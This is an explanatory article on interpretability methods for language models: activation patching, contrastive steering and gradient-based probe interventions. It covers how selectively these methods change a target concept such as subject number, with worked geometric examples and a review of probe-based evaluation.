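# How selectively activation patching, contrastive steering and gradient-based interventions change a neural network's concepts

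## Activations, concepts and three ways to change them

In an activation intervention, researchers change some of the numbers that a neural network computes partway through a run, let the rest of the run proceed as usual, and observe the effect on the output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, use these interventions to test claims such as "this language model picks the verb form using an internal record of whether the subject is singular or plural". If the claim is right, changing that record should change the verb. But the intervention may also alter other things, and then researchers can't tell which alteration changed the verb. An intervention is selective to the extent that it leaves those other things unchanged.

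### Activations, probes and bases

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it predicts the verb in "the boy with the keys locks the door", it should choose "locks" rather than "lock" because the subject is "boy", even though the plural noun "keys" comes directly before the verb. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences of this form to test interventions on BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. The interventions are meant to change the number of the subject (singular or plural) without changing the number of the nearer noun. Subject number is therefore the target concept, and the number of "keys" is a non-target concept.

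Most current language models are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long. That vector is an activation, written *h* below. A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, which is how anything about "boy" can reach the position where the model predicts the verb. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites *h*; each adds its output to it:

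*h*(after the layer) = *h*(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

At each position, one running vector therefore passes through all the layers. Interpretability researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts this vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. An edit to *h* at a middle layer affects the output both directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through every later component that takes the edited vector as input.

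"Concept" is a looser term. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. Subject number fits this definition, since the same distinction between singular and plural applies in "the boy with the keys" and "the engine behind the trains". The definition also includes concepts that people have no name for. Tests of selectivity mostly cannot cover these, because an experimenter needs labelled examples of any concept that might have changed, so side effects on unlabelled concepts go unnoticed.

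Researchers test whether an activation carries a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from *h*. A linear probe for grammatical number computes *w · h* + *b* and returns "plural" when the result is positive; the vector *w* is its readout direction. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Interventions are meant to test whether the model uses the information.

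A basis is a set of directions used to describe an activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 1). We can describe it as 3 units of the first number and 1 of the second, or as 2 units of the direction (1, 1) plus 1 unit of the direction (1, −1). Both descriptions are exact, but setting the second part to zero gives (3, 0) in the first basis and (2, 2) in the second. The basis therefore determines what a partial change does and which non-target concepts it disturbs.

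Some bases for describing activations are more likely to be interpretable than others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains why by considering two weight matrices applied in a row. If there is nothing between them, one can rotate the intermediate vector by any amount, build the reverse rotation into the second matrix and get the same output, so there is no special reason to interpret the vector's individual numbers. If a nonlinear function is applied to each number separately, arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the output. The outputs of this function are called neurons, and they are more likely to be individually meaningful. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also work with learned directions and with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite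 an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

### The three interventions in one notation

Let *h* be the activation at a chosen layer and position while the model processes the original sentence, and *h′* the vector that replaces it.

**Activation patching** needs a second input. The researcher runs the model on, say, "the boys with the keys", stores the activation at the same place, and puts it into the run on the original sentence:

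*h′* = *h*(source)

A partial patch replaces only a chosen part. If *P* is the operation that extracts that part, then

*h′* = *h* − *Ph* + *Ph*(source)

The replaced part of the activation may be a group of neurons, a set of learned directions, or the subspace in which a probe measures the concept. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls such replacements interchange interventions, because they set variables inside the network to the values they would have had under a different input. In the distributed version, the researcher converts the activation to another basis, makes the exchange there, and converts the result back.

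**Contrastive activation addition** (CAA) needs two labelled sets of inputs, for instance sentences with plural subjects and sentences with singular ones. The researcher averages the activations in each set, subtracts one mean from the other to get a vector *v*, and adds a multiple of it:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Rimsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* to steer a chat model's behaviour. An earlier technique took the difference in activations between two prompts. They used hundreds of varied pairs to reduce noise in the vector, and added it at every token position after the prompt.

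**A gradient-derived intervention** needs neither a second input at the time of the change nor a difference of means, only a score *S* that one can differentiate with respect to *h*. The gradient *g* lists how fast the score rises for a small increase in each number of *h*, and so points in the direction of steepest increase. The researcher takes one or more steps along it:

*h′* = *h* + *ηg*, where *g* = ∇*S*(*h*)

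The result then depends on the choice of score. Canby and colleagues trained a probe on subject number and moved the activation until the probe favoured the opposite value, limiting how far each entry of the activation could shift. Training the probe still requires labelled data. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) object that the boundary a probe learns between singular and plural may not match how the model uses number. They take the score from the model's output instead. For the sentence about the boy, the score would be the logit of "lock" minus the logit of "locks".

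The subtraction matters because a step that aims only to raise the logit of "lock" may raise the logit of "locks" even more. Let *d* be the vector for "lock" in the output matrix minus the vector for "locks". Khorasani and colleagues prove that, at the last layer, a step of length *ε* can widen the margin between the words by at most *ε*‖*d*‖, and that a step along *d* achieves this. A step of the same length along the vector for "lock" widens the margin by *ε*‖*d*‖ cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between that vector and *d*. If *θ* is greater than 90 degrees, the step narrows the margin even though it raises the logit of "lock".

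Patching, like CAA, is a form of addition, since *h* + (*h*(source) − *h*) = *h*(source). It takes the difference between the activations for one pair of inputs and adds it at full strength to *h*, one of the two activations used to compute it. CAA averages such differences and applies the result to sentences outside those pairs. Averaging removes random variation between the pairs but keeps anything that differs systematically between the two sets. If the sentences with plural subjects also contain more plural nouns near the verb, *v* will partly reflect both differences.

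The methods also differ in how they depend on the original activation. A patch replaces it, whatever its value was. CAA adds the same vector whether the activation already expresses the concept strongly or barely expresses it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this one of CAA's major limitations, because the strength *α* alone does not determine how the model behaves afterwards. The direction of a gradient can differ for every input, because the researcher recomputes it at each activation. But when the score is a difference of logits, the gradient at the last layer is *d* for every sentence.

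### Two uses of gradients

Researchers use gradients in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the formula *h′* = *h* + *ηg*, the gradient *g* is the direction of the change. In other methods, the gradient only helps a researcher decide which parts of the network to change, and the change comes from a second input.

Edge attribution patching, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, is a case of this. Suppose *M* measures the model's preference for "lock" over "locks", and a researcher wants to know which of many connections between components would alter *M* if one patched them. Trying each in turn takes a separate run per connection. The gradient offers an estimate for all of them together:

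change in *M* ≈ ∇*M*(*h*) · (*h*(source) − *h*)

where *h* now stands for the signal along one connection. Two forward runs supply the differences and one backward pass supplies the gradients. The researcher ranks the connections by the size of the estimate and keeps those at the top. Because the estimate assumes that *M* responds in a straight line, it can go wrong where effects are nonlinear or where several connections interact.

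Khorasani and colleagues make the same distinction. Patching and its gradient approximation locate the components that carry an effect, whereas their own method assumes the place of intervention is already known and computes a direction for the change.

The two uses of the gradient put selectivity at risk in different ways. When the gradient is the direction, moving along *g* can also change non-target concepts. When the gradient selects the units, the values put into them come from a real sentence, but the selected units may also encode non-target concepts. Ranking units by their effect on the verb favours those with a large effect, even if they also encode the number of "keys".

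### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues judge an intervention by its completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully it changes the target concept. If an intervention is meant to make the subject plural, nothing in the activation should still mark the subject as singular afterward. Selectivity is how little it changes everything else, which in this example is whether the nearer noun is singular or plural.

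Either one alone is trivial to achieve. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, as they note, but has no use. At the other extreme, a researcher could replace the activations at every position of a layer with those from "the girls with the key". All later computation depends on those activations, so the rest of the run would be identical to a run on that sentence. This makes the subject fully plural, but it also makes the nearer noun singular and turns the boy into several girls. Using "the boys with the keys" as the source avoids these side effects, but replacing everything is then the same as running the model on that sentence, and the researcher learns only that the model writes "lock" after it. An informative experiment has to change the concept by changing only a limited part of the network.

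Both properties matter because they affect what a researcher can infer from an intervention. Suppose an intervention is meant to make the subject of "the boy with the key" plural, and the model's prediction changes from "locks" to "lock". If only the subject's number changed, this is good evidence that the model uses subject number to choose the verb. But if the intervention also made "key" plural, a model that matches the verb only to the last noun would produce the same change. The result then wouldn't show whether the model follows the correct grammatical rule.

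Poor selectivity mostly undermines positive findings, while poor completeness mostly undermines negative ones. If the verb stays at "locks", the model may not use subject number, or the intervention may have left enough of the original value in place for later layers to use. Even a complete change at one place does not fully establish a negative finding, because a copy of the information elsewhere in the network can maintain the behaviour.

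Researchers can look for side effects in hidden states, output tokens and longer behaviour, and finding none in one place does not rule them out in the others. To check hidden states, they can apply a probe for the nearer noun's number before and after the intervention. Canby and colleagues do this with probes that they train separately from those used to make the change. This test detects changes in what a probe can decode, whether or not the model uses that information. To check output tokens, researchers can look at the next verb. After "the boy with the keys that", it should agree with "keys", so an intervention on the subject, "boy", should leave "open" more likely than "opens". This test comes closer to what the model uses, but it covers only the prompts and words that someone chose to check. Longer behaviour includes whole answers and scores on unrelated tasks. Checking it matters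 most for steering, because the added vector acts on token after token and small disturbances can build up. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the side effects of steering vectors as well as testing whether the steering works.

Papers use "selectivity" in different senses. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define it as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They worried that a probe might score well by memorising words, so their control tasks give each word a random label that stays the same in all contexts, which a probe can only learn by memorising. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent against 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0, while an MLP probe reached 97.3 against 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The procedure doesn't involve intervening on the network,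 and intervening along a direction taken from a selective probe can still disturb other concepts.

The older sense is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports it for probes on hidden states in an experiment that also involves patching, so the word can appear alongside an intervention without describing what the intervention did. "Completeness" also has a second meaning. Barez and colleagues use it for the share of a behaviour that a set of identified components accounts for, which measures how much an explanation covers but not how thoroughly a concept has been changed.

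## What geometry predicts about side effects and the choice of basis

If a network reads its concepts linearly, a researcher can work out an intervention's side effects before running it. Let *δ* = *h′* − *h* be the change that the intervention makes to an activation, and let *w*(B) be the readout direction of a non-target concept B. The reading of B goes from *w*(B) · *h* to *w*(B) · (*h* + *δ*), so

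ΔB = *w*(B) · *δ*

and B stays put only if *δ* is perpendicular to *w*(B). The formula holds for patching, contrastive addition and gradient steps alike. They differ in the *δ* they supply, and a small example is enough to show how.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose, as an example, that an activation has two numbers and encodes two concepts, a target A and a non-target B. The readout direction of A is (1, 0), so the reading of A is the first number. The readout direction of B is (0.6, 0.8). The two readouts overlap because both use the first number.

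To raise A by one unit and leave B alone, *δ* must have a first number of 1 and satisfy 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × *δ*₂ = 0. The only solution is (1, −0.75), where the negative second number cancels what the first adds to B. The direction that changes A alone is therefore about 37 degrees away from the direction that reads A here. The vector that raises B alone by one unit is (0, 1.25).

| Intervention aimed at A | *δ* | ΔA | ΔB |
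|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole vector from an input that differs only in A | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| Patch only the first coordinate from that input | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Patch only the second coordinate from that input | (0, −0.75) | 0 | −0.6 |
| Add a contrast vector with half a unit of B mixed in | (1, −0.125) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take a gradient step on the reading of A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |

Patching the whole vector changes only A because the two inputs differ only in A, so the researcher doesn't need to know the readout for either concept. Patching one coordinate at a time loses this selectivity. The first coordinate alone also changes B by 0.6, and the second alone changes only B. These two changes to B cancel in the full patch.

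The gradient of a linear reading *w · h* is *w*, so a gradient step changes a concept by moving the activation along that concept's readout direction. Patching the first coordinate gives the same result because a patch that swaps only the component along a probe's readout direction also moves the activation along that direction. The source input determines only how far the activation moves. Such a patch therefore has the same side effects as a gradient step on the same probe.

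A researcher can patch selectively by replacing only part of an activation. Any activation in the example equals its A reading times (1, −0.75) plus its B reading times (0, 1.25). Replacing only the first term with the one from the source input changes A alone, even when the source input also differs in B. This is a distributed interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues include in their theory because replacing individual neurons cannot isolate concepts spread over overlapping sets of neurons. It requires the researcher to know both readouts or learn a basis that separates them.

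*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It gives each concept a representation vector, which the network adds to an activation when the concept is present, and a probe vector, which reads the concept. Reading works if each representation vector is nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' probes, even if it isn't perpendicular to their representation vectors. In the example, the representation vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) have a cosine of −0.6, but adding either one doesn't change the reading of the other concept.

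Two common checks therefore don't show that steering one concept spares another. The first is a low cosine between the two concepts' steering vectors, but the relevant comparison is between one concept's steering vector and the other's readout. The second is a high cosine between a steering vector and a probe for the same concept. The contaminated contrast vector (1, −0.125) has a cosine of 0.99 with the readout of A, while the perfectly selective vector has a cosine of only 0.8.

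### How other concepts get into the change

The half unit of B in the contrast vector could come from ordinary data. If B is present in 75 per cent of the inputs with A and 25 per cent of those without it, the difference of means contains one unit of A and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 units of B. In the subject–verb sentences, B could be a plural noun near the verb. Adding more sentences with the same imbalance would not remove the half unit.

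Patching from a single source does not average out differences in other concepts. A source that differs from the original in both A and B gives (1, −0.75) + (0, 1.25) = (1, 0.5), and B moves as much as A. Cleaner pairs would help. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define the direction that changes a concept through pairs of prompts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that change the model's predictions about the target concept but not about any other concept that can vary independently. Such pairs are hard to find in practice, so they build their steering vectors another way.

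Gradient steps on a probe can also inherit bias from the data. In a hypothetical example from Park and colleagues, French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on such texts could pick up gender as well. In the two-number example, adding half of B's readout to the probe for A gives the direction (1.3, 0.4). A step along it changes A by 1.3 and B by 1.1, or about 0.85 units of B per unit of A, compared with 0.6 for the clean readout.

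Better data cannot remove every overlap if the network stores more concepts than the activation has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this arrangement superposition and demonstrates it in small networks with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. If the example gains a third concept C with readout (0, 1), C must fall by 0.75, because (1, −0.75) is the only *δ* that moves A by one unit and B by none. Some of the toy networks arranged features as a pentagon, with five directions spaced evenly in a plane. If each concept is read along its own direction, a unit step along one raises its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers the other two by 0.81. The paper states that it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

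In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to hold *m* concepts if at most *k* are active at once and a linear probe must read each one to within a fixed error. They find that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough and about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the probe can be nonlinear, *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough, so a linear probe needs roughly *k* times as many.

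Their construction keeps the overlap between any two concepts below *ε*/*k*, where *ε* is the tolerated error, so *k* active concepts together cannot disturb a reading by more than *ε*. This bound assumes that each concept's value stays between −1 and 1. Steering one concept to 10 changes each overlapping concept's reading by 10 times the overlap, and the bound no longer applies. Superposition may disturb the network's own readings only slightly and still cause noticeable spillover under strong steering.

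### An inner product that matches reading to changing

An inner product combines two vectors into a number, and the vectors count as perpendicular when that number is zero. The usual inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Others insert a matrix *K*, giving *uᵀKv*. In the example, let *K* have the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). The two overlapping readouts are perpendicular under this inner product, and multiplying the readout of A by *K* gives (1, −0.75), the vector that changes A alone.

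Park and colleagues look for such a *K* at the output of a language model, where the probability of a word depends on the product of the last activation and that word's output vector. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the readouts of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that if there are enough such concepts to span the space, multiplying by *K* turns each readout into the direction that changes that concept alone.

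Training does not pick out this inner product. One could multiply every final activation by an invertible matrix, compensate in the output vectors, and get the same probabilities with different angles. Park and colleagues therefore add an assumption: for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, doesn't tell us whether it refers to a woman. The assumption narrows the options to a family with *d* free parameters. Without a principle for choosing among them, they take the simplest member, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the output vectors:

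*δ* ∝ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *w*

where *γ* stands for the output vector of a random word.

They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, mostly grammatical and lexical ones. For 26 of the concepts, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king", lined up with a common direction far better than differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, except for some related ones such as verb forms. Adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

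*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what the perpendicular directions show, because the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including places where it should not. Golechha and colleagues raise a similar objection, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026) summarise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Near-perpendicularity is normal in high dimensions (two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016), and multiplying by an inverse covariance can increase it.

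Adding *δ* to the final activation changes the log of the ratio between two words' probabilities by exactly *δ* · (*γ*₁ − *γ*₂), whatever the context. If *δ* = *Kw*, where *w* is the gender readout, and the words are "King" and "king", this change is the causal inner product of *w* with the difference between the two words' vectors. The steering test therefore measures the same quantity as the test for perpendicular concepts. Steering with this vector does leave capitalisation unchanged, but if most directions would do the same, the result is weak evidence that this particular *K* captures the structure of concepts.

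### From ratios to probabilities

Even a perfect result of this kind preserves only the ratios between probabilities. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.4, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.5, and that an intervention raises only the logit of "mother", by 2. The probabilities become 0.24, 0.45 and 0.31. The ratio of "father" to "friend" is still 4 to 5, but "friend", which has no gender, loses more than a third of its probability. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states a stricter condition, "causal selectivity", under which adding the direction for one attribute must leave the probability of another unchanged.

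Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, derive a step that aims at probabilities directly. They describe adding a probe's weights to an activation as a "type mismatch", because the weights are a rule for measuring activations and not a displacement of them. Their alternative, dual steering, moves the model's average output vector along the readout, where the average weights each word by its current probability. For a small step of size *ε* this means solving

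Cov(*γ* | *h*) *δ* = *ε w*

The formula resembles the one from 2023, except that the covariance now weights words by their current probabilities, so it has to be recomputed as the activation moves. Among all activations with the same probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the distribution also separates cleanly into the target concept and everything else, this activation best preserves everything else.

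The proof requires that the probe's reading alone determines the probability of the concept, wherever the activation moves. Park, Nief and colleagues call this requirement stringent, but their experiments suggest that dual steering can help even when it isn't met. They steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs towards third-person forms after a phrase ending "costs US taxpayers to build and". Simply adding the probe vector gave considerable probability to the unrelated word "to" in the process. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

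Plain addition sometimes kept the total probability of such word pairs steady, typically when the added vector was a difference of mean activations instead of a difference of mean output vectors. This is some support for contrastive vectors, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift considerably. These results are about the vector that feeds the final softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, while steering usually happens many layers earlier.

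### What happens when the basis changes

If a network is changed to store *Mh* in place of an activation vector *h*, where *M* is an invertible matrix, and its later layers undo the multiplication, its output stays the same for every input. An intervention that tests what the network computes should have the same effect in the original and changed networks, but some interventions have different effects.

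Activations and differences between activations become *Mh* and *Mv*. A readout has to transform the other way, to (*Mᵀ*)⁻¹*w*, so that it still gives the same reading. Whole-vector patching and the addition of a fixed difference vector therefore make the same change as before. A gradient transforms like a readout. If a researcher adds (*Mᵀ*)⁻¹*g* in the second network and translates the result back into the coordinates of the first, the step is

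*δ* = *M*⁻¹(*Mᵀ*)⁻¹*g* = (*MᵀM*)⁻¹*g*

This points along *g* for every possible gradient only if *M* is a rotation or reflection, perhaps with a uniform change of scale.

Let *M* double the second coordinate. The gradient step for B changes from (0.6, 0.8), which changed B by 1 and A by 0.6, to (0.6, 0.2), which changes B by 0.52 and A by 0.6. The side effect on A per unit change in B therefore rises from 0.6 to about 1.15, even though the network computes the same function. The gradient step for A stays at (1, 0) because the readout of A does not use the second coordinate. Checking one concept may therefore miss the problem in another.

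Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning readouts into displacements gives consistent results under every invertible change of basis, except the rule that always returns zero. Anyone who steers with a probe's weights has therefore chosen an inner product, usually the ordinary dot product, and usually doesn't state that choice.

A better choice of coordinates can also make gradient steps selective. If the new coordinates are the readings of A and B, the gradient step for A, translated back to the original coordinates, is (1, −0.75). In this case, the matrix (*MᵀM*)⁻¹ is the *K* of the earlier example, so using the causal inner product amounts to taking an ordinary gradient step in better coordinates. Dual steering also amounts to this, but its coordinates change from one activation to the next.

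Rotations are harmless for full gradient steps but not for methods that treat coordinates one by one. For the same clean pair as before, whose difference is (1, −0.75), patching only the component along (1, 1)/√2 produces a change of (0.125, 0.125). This moves A by 0.125 and B by 0.175, so an intervention meant for A now affects B more.

Sign-based gradient steps have the same weakness. They use only the sign of each gradient entry and move every coordinate by the same amount. This is the most efficient step when a researcher limits how far each coordinate may move, as Canby and colleagues did. For B, such a step is (1, 1) in the original coordinates and changes A by 0.71 per unit of B. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same method gives a step along (0, 1), and A doesn't change. This improvement is luck, and another rotation could have increased the change in A.

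A contrast vector's side effects come from the data, while those of a gradient step come partly from the choice of coordinates. Both factors affect the side effects of a partial patch, which is one reason researchers repeat patching experiments in several bases.

### Which parts of a transformer have a preferred basis

Where one intervenes in the transformer determines whether a change of basis is a real possibility or only a mathematical one. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a basis privileged if something about the network makes concepts more likely to align with the basis's axes.

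MLP neurons have a privileged basis because their nonlinearity rules out arbitrary rotations, so patching a single neuron is well defined. It may still not be selective, because under superposition concepts tend not to line up with individual neurons. Gradient steps remain partly ambiguous because they depend on how each neuron is scaled. With a ReLU, doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but this rescaling raised the side effect from 0.6 to 1.15 in the earlier example.

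Inside an attention head, by contrast, the angles and lengths among query vectors reflect one particular set of weights, not the function the model computes. The head compares a query from one position with key vectors from others, and only their products matter. Yao and colleagues point out that one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys. A gradient step on a query also depends on this choice of matrix. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the choice but still allows stretching.

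Steering is usually applied to the residual stream, where normalisation limits the choice of basis in most models. Attention heads and MLPs read from the stream and write to it through matrices, which could absorb any invertible *M* if the stream were not normalised before each read. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that the matrices that follow RMSNorm can absorb a change of basis only if it is a rotation or reflection with a uniform change of scale. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, allows an additional shift that has no effect on the readouts.

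This is compatible with the claim that training leaves the inner product open, because the training objective depends only on the output probabilities and does not determine the angles. The normalisation step does determine them for a given model that reads its residual stream in this way, so the direction of a gradient step in the residual stream is a property of the model's function. That direction need not be selective, because the normalisation does not make the readouts of different concepts perpendicular.

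Single coordinates of the stream remain arbitrary as far as the architecture goes, because a rotation would mix them. Training may still make some of them special, since Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's update separately, which depends on the basis. Studies have also found a few outlier dimensions with unusually large values, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call "rogue dimensions". These outliers show that the coordinates of a trained model are not interchangeable, but it doesn't follow that each carries its own concept, which is the claim that matters for selectivity. The stream therefore has at most a weak preferred basis.

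Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one set of weights and that its geometry is a fact about that model. They argue, however, that a finding which depends on the coordinates should be treated as specific to those weights until someone shows that it holds across training runs. This may not matter much for practical steering, where the researcher wants to control the model at hand, but it matters more when the intervention is supposed to be evidence about how models of this kind work.

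### Where the linear account stops

The formula ΔB = *w*(B) · *δ* is exact if B is a linear reading of the activation being changed. If the model computes B several layers later, *w*(B) has to be the gradient of that later reading, and the formula holds only for small steps. Murphy and Brostow average such gradients over many contexts and use the formula to predict the whole pattern of side effects of steering towards a word. For example, steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", in proportion to how much each word's gradient overlaps with that of "dog". The prediction also treats the normalising factor as constant.

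A large step breaks that assumption. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10. The addition leaves the readings of every other concept unchanged, but it lengthens the activation to about 14.1, so the next normalisation shrinks all of those readings by 29 per cent. The size of this effect varies with the layer. As Yao and colleagues note, contrastive activation addition equalises the length of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, while the activations themselves grow longer from layer to layer. The same *α* therefore produces a proportionally larger change early in the network.

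Nonlinear layers cause a different kind of error. Suppose a neuron outputs zero until the reading of B reaches 1, and the current reading is 0.2. The neuron's gradient is zero, so the linear account predicts that a step of any size will have no effect. This is correct for a step that raises the reading by 0.5, but a step that raises it by 2 has a large effect. The opposite error also occurs, because a linear probe would register a small overlap as spillover even though a neuron's threshold can keep that overlap from having any effect.

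Some concepts do not have a single direction. Yao and colleagues cite work on days of the week and months, which certain models arrange in a circle and compute with using a two-dimensional subspace. Moving from Monday to Tuesday therefore takes a different vector than moving from Thursday to Friday, and adding the same difference vector to every day will push some days off the circle. More generally, adding a large vector may move an activation outside the range that later layers normally receive, where readouts fitted to ordinary activations are unreliable.

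## Probe tests of gradient-based interventions

The linear formula for side effects is useful only if a researcher already knows how the network reads each concept. Canby and colleagues instead measured side effects after intervening. They changed subject number in language models with six methods, three of which follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

### Separate probes for changing and measuring

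A researcher can't use the same probe to make a change and to judge it. If the method moves an activation until the probe returns "plural", the probe will return "plural" whatever else has happened. Canby and colleagues therefore trained interventional probes to make the change and validation probes to measure it, using separate data for each set. The data came from a corpus of more than a million Wikipedia sentences that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg published in 2016. Each set of probes got 40 per cent of the sentences, and the remaining 20 per cent were used for testing.

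They also removed examples from the validation probes' training data until the grammatical number of the subject and that of the nearer noun were independent. In ordinary text, the two are correlated. Among test sentences with a nearer noun, that noun is plural in about 29 per cent of those with a plural subject, but in only 14 per cent of those with a singular subject. A subject probe trained on such sentences could partly rely on the nearer noun, and its output would then mix up the target with the side effect.

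A validation probe returns a probability for each value of a concept. Canby and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For an intervention that gives the target concept a new value, completeness is

*C* = 1 − TV(*P*after, *P*goal)

where *P*goal puts all the probability on the new value. With only two values, *C* is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the new one. If the aim is to make "boy" plural and the probe afterwards gives "plural" 0.9, *C* is 0.9.

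Selectivity compares the non-target probe's output before and after the change:

*S* = 1 − TV(*P*after, *P*before) / *m*

Here *m* is the largest shift possible from the starting point, which is the larger of 1 − min(*P*before) and max(*P*before). Suppose the probe for "keys" gives "plural" 0.9 before the intervention and 0.6 afterwards. The distance is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, so *S* is about 0.67. Canby and colleagues average both scores over the test sentences and combine them into reliability, their harmonic mean:

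*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so doing nothing earns a reliability near zero.

About 83 per cent of the 305,000 test sentences have no noun of the relevant kind before the verb. These can count towards completeness, but the selectivity scores use only the remaining 50,000 or so.

### How a gradient attack changes a concept

The gradient-based methods in this comparison began as adversarial attacks, which are small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used probes to alter a model's activations and observed how its syntactic behaviour changed. The effects were predictable, but *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) notes that they were not robust across models or probes. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) developed the attack-based form of these interventions in *Competence-Based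 Analysis of Language Models*.

To change the subject of "the boy with the keys" from singular to plural in the activation *h*, the researcher first trains an MLP probe to predict subject number from *h*. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to "plural", so it is high when the probe predicts "singular". Backpropagation through the probe gives the gradient of *L* with respect to *h*. This calculation does not use the language model's later layers. The researcher then moves *h* to lower the loss, but keeps it within the L∞ ball of radius *ε* around its original value, so no component changes by more than *ε*.

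The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses up the whole allowance in one step:

*h′* = *h* − *ε* sgn(∇*L*)

Each number in the activation moves up or down by exactly *ε*, unless its gradient is zero. A small *ε* can still produce a long step. In the 12-layer BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers, the step is *ε*√768 long, or about 28*ε*. Because the method keeps only the signs of the gradient, its side effects depend on the basis, as the previous section showed.

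With a nonlinear probe, the gradient changes as the activation moves, so signs that were right at the start may be wrong by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps, 40 in this study, and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it clips any number that has moved more than *ε* from its starting value. With *ε* = 0.1 and steps of 0.03, for example, four steps in the same direction would change a number by 0.12, so PGD reduces the change to 0.1.

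AutoAttack is only partly gradient-based. It runs several attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and the Square attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradient.

### Linear removal and linear reversal

The other three methods use linear probes. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for subject number and deletes the part of every activation that lies along its readout direction. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, deletes that direction too, and continues for a chosen number of rounds. If the resulting directions *w* have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the outcome is

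*h′* = *h* − Σ (*w* · *h*) *w*

RLACE also deletes a set of directions, but it searches for them all at once. It trains a classifier to predict the concept while training a projection to make that prediction fail.

AlterRep starts from INLP's directions but gives the concept a new value instead of removing it. To make the subject plural, it puts each deleted component back on the plural side of the classifier's boundary:

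*h′* = *h* − Σ (*w* · *h*) *w* + *α* Σ |*w* · *h*| *w*

At *α* = 1, a component already on the plural side stays where it is, and one on the singular side moves to its mirror image. The size of the change therefore depends on the original activation, unlike in contrastive addition.

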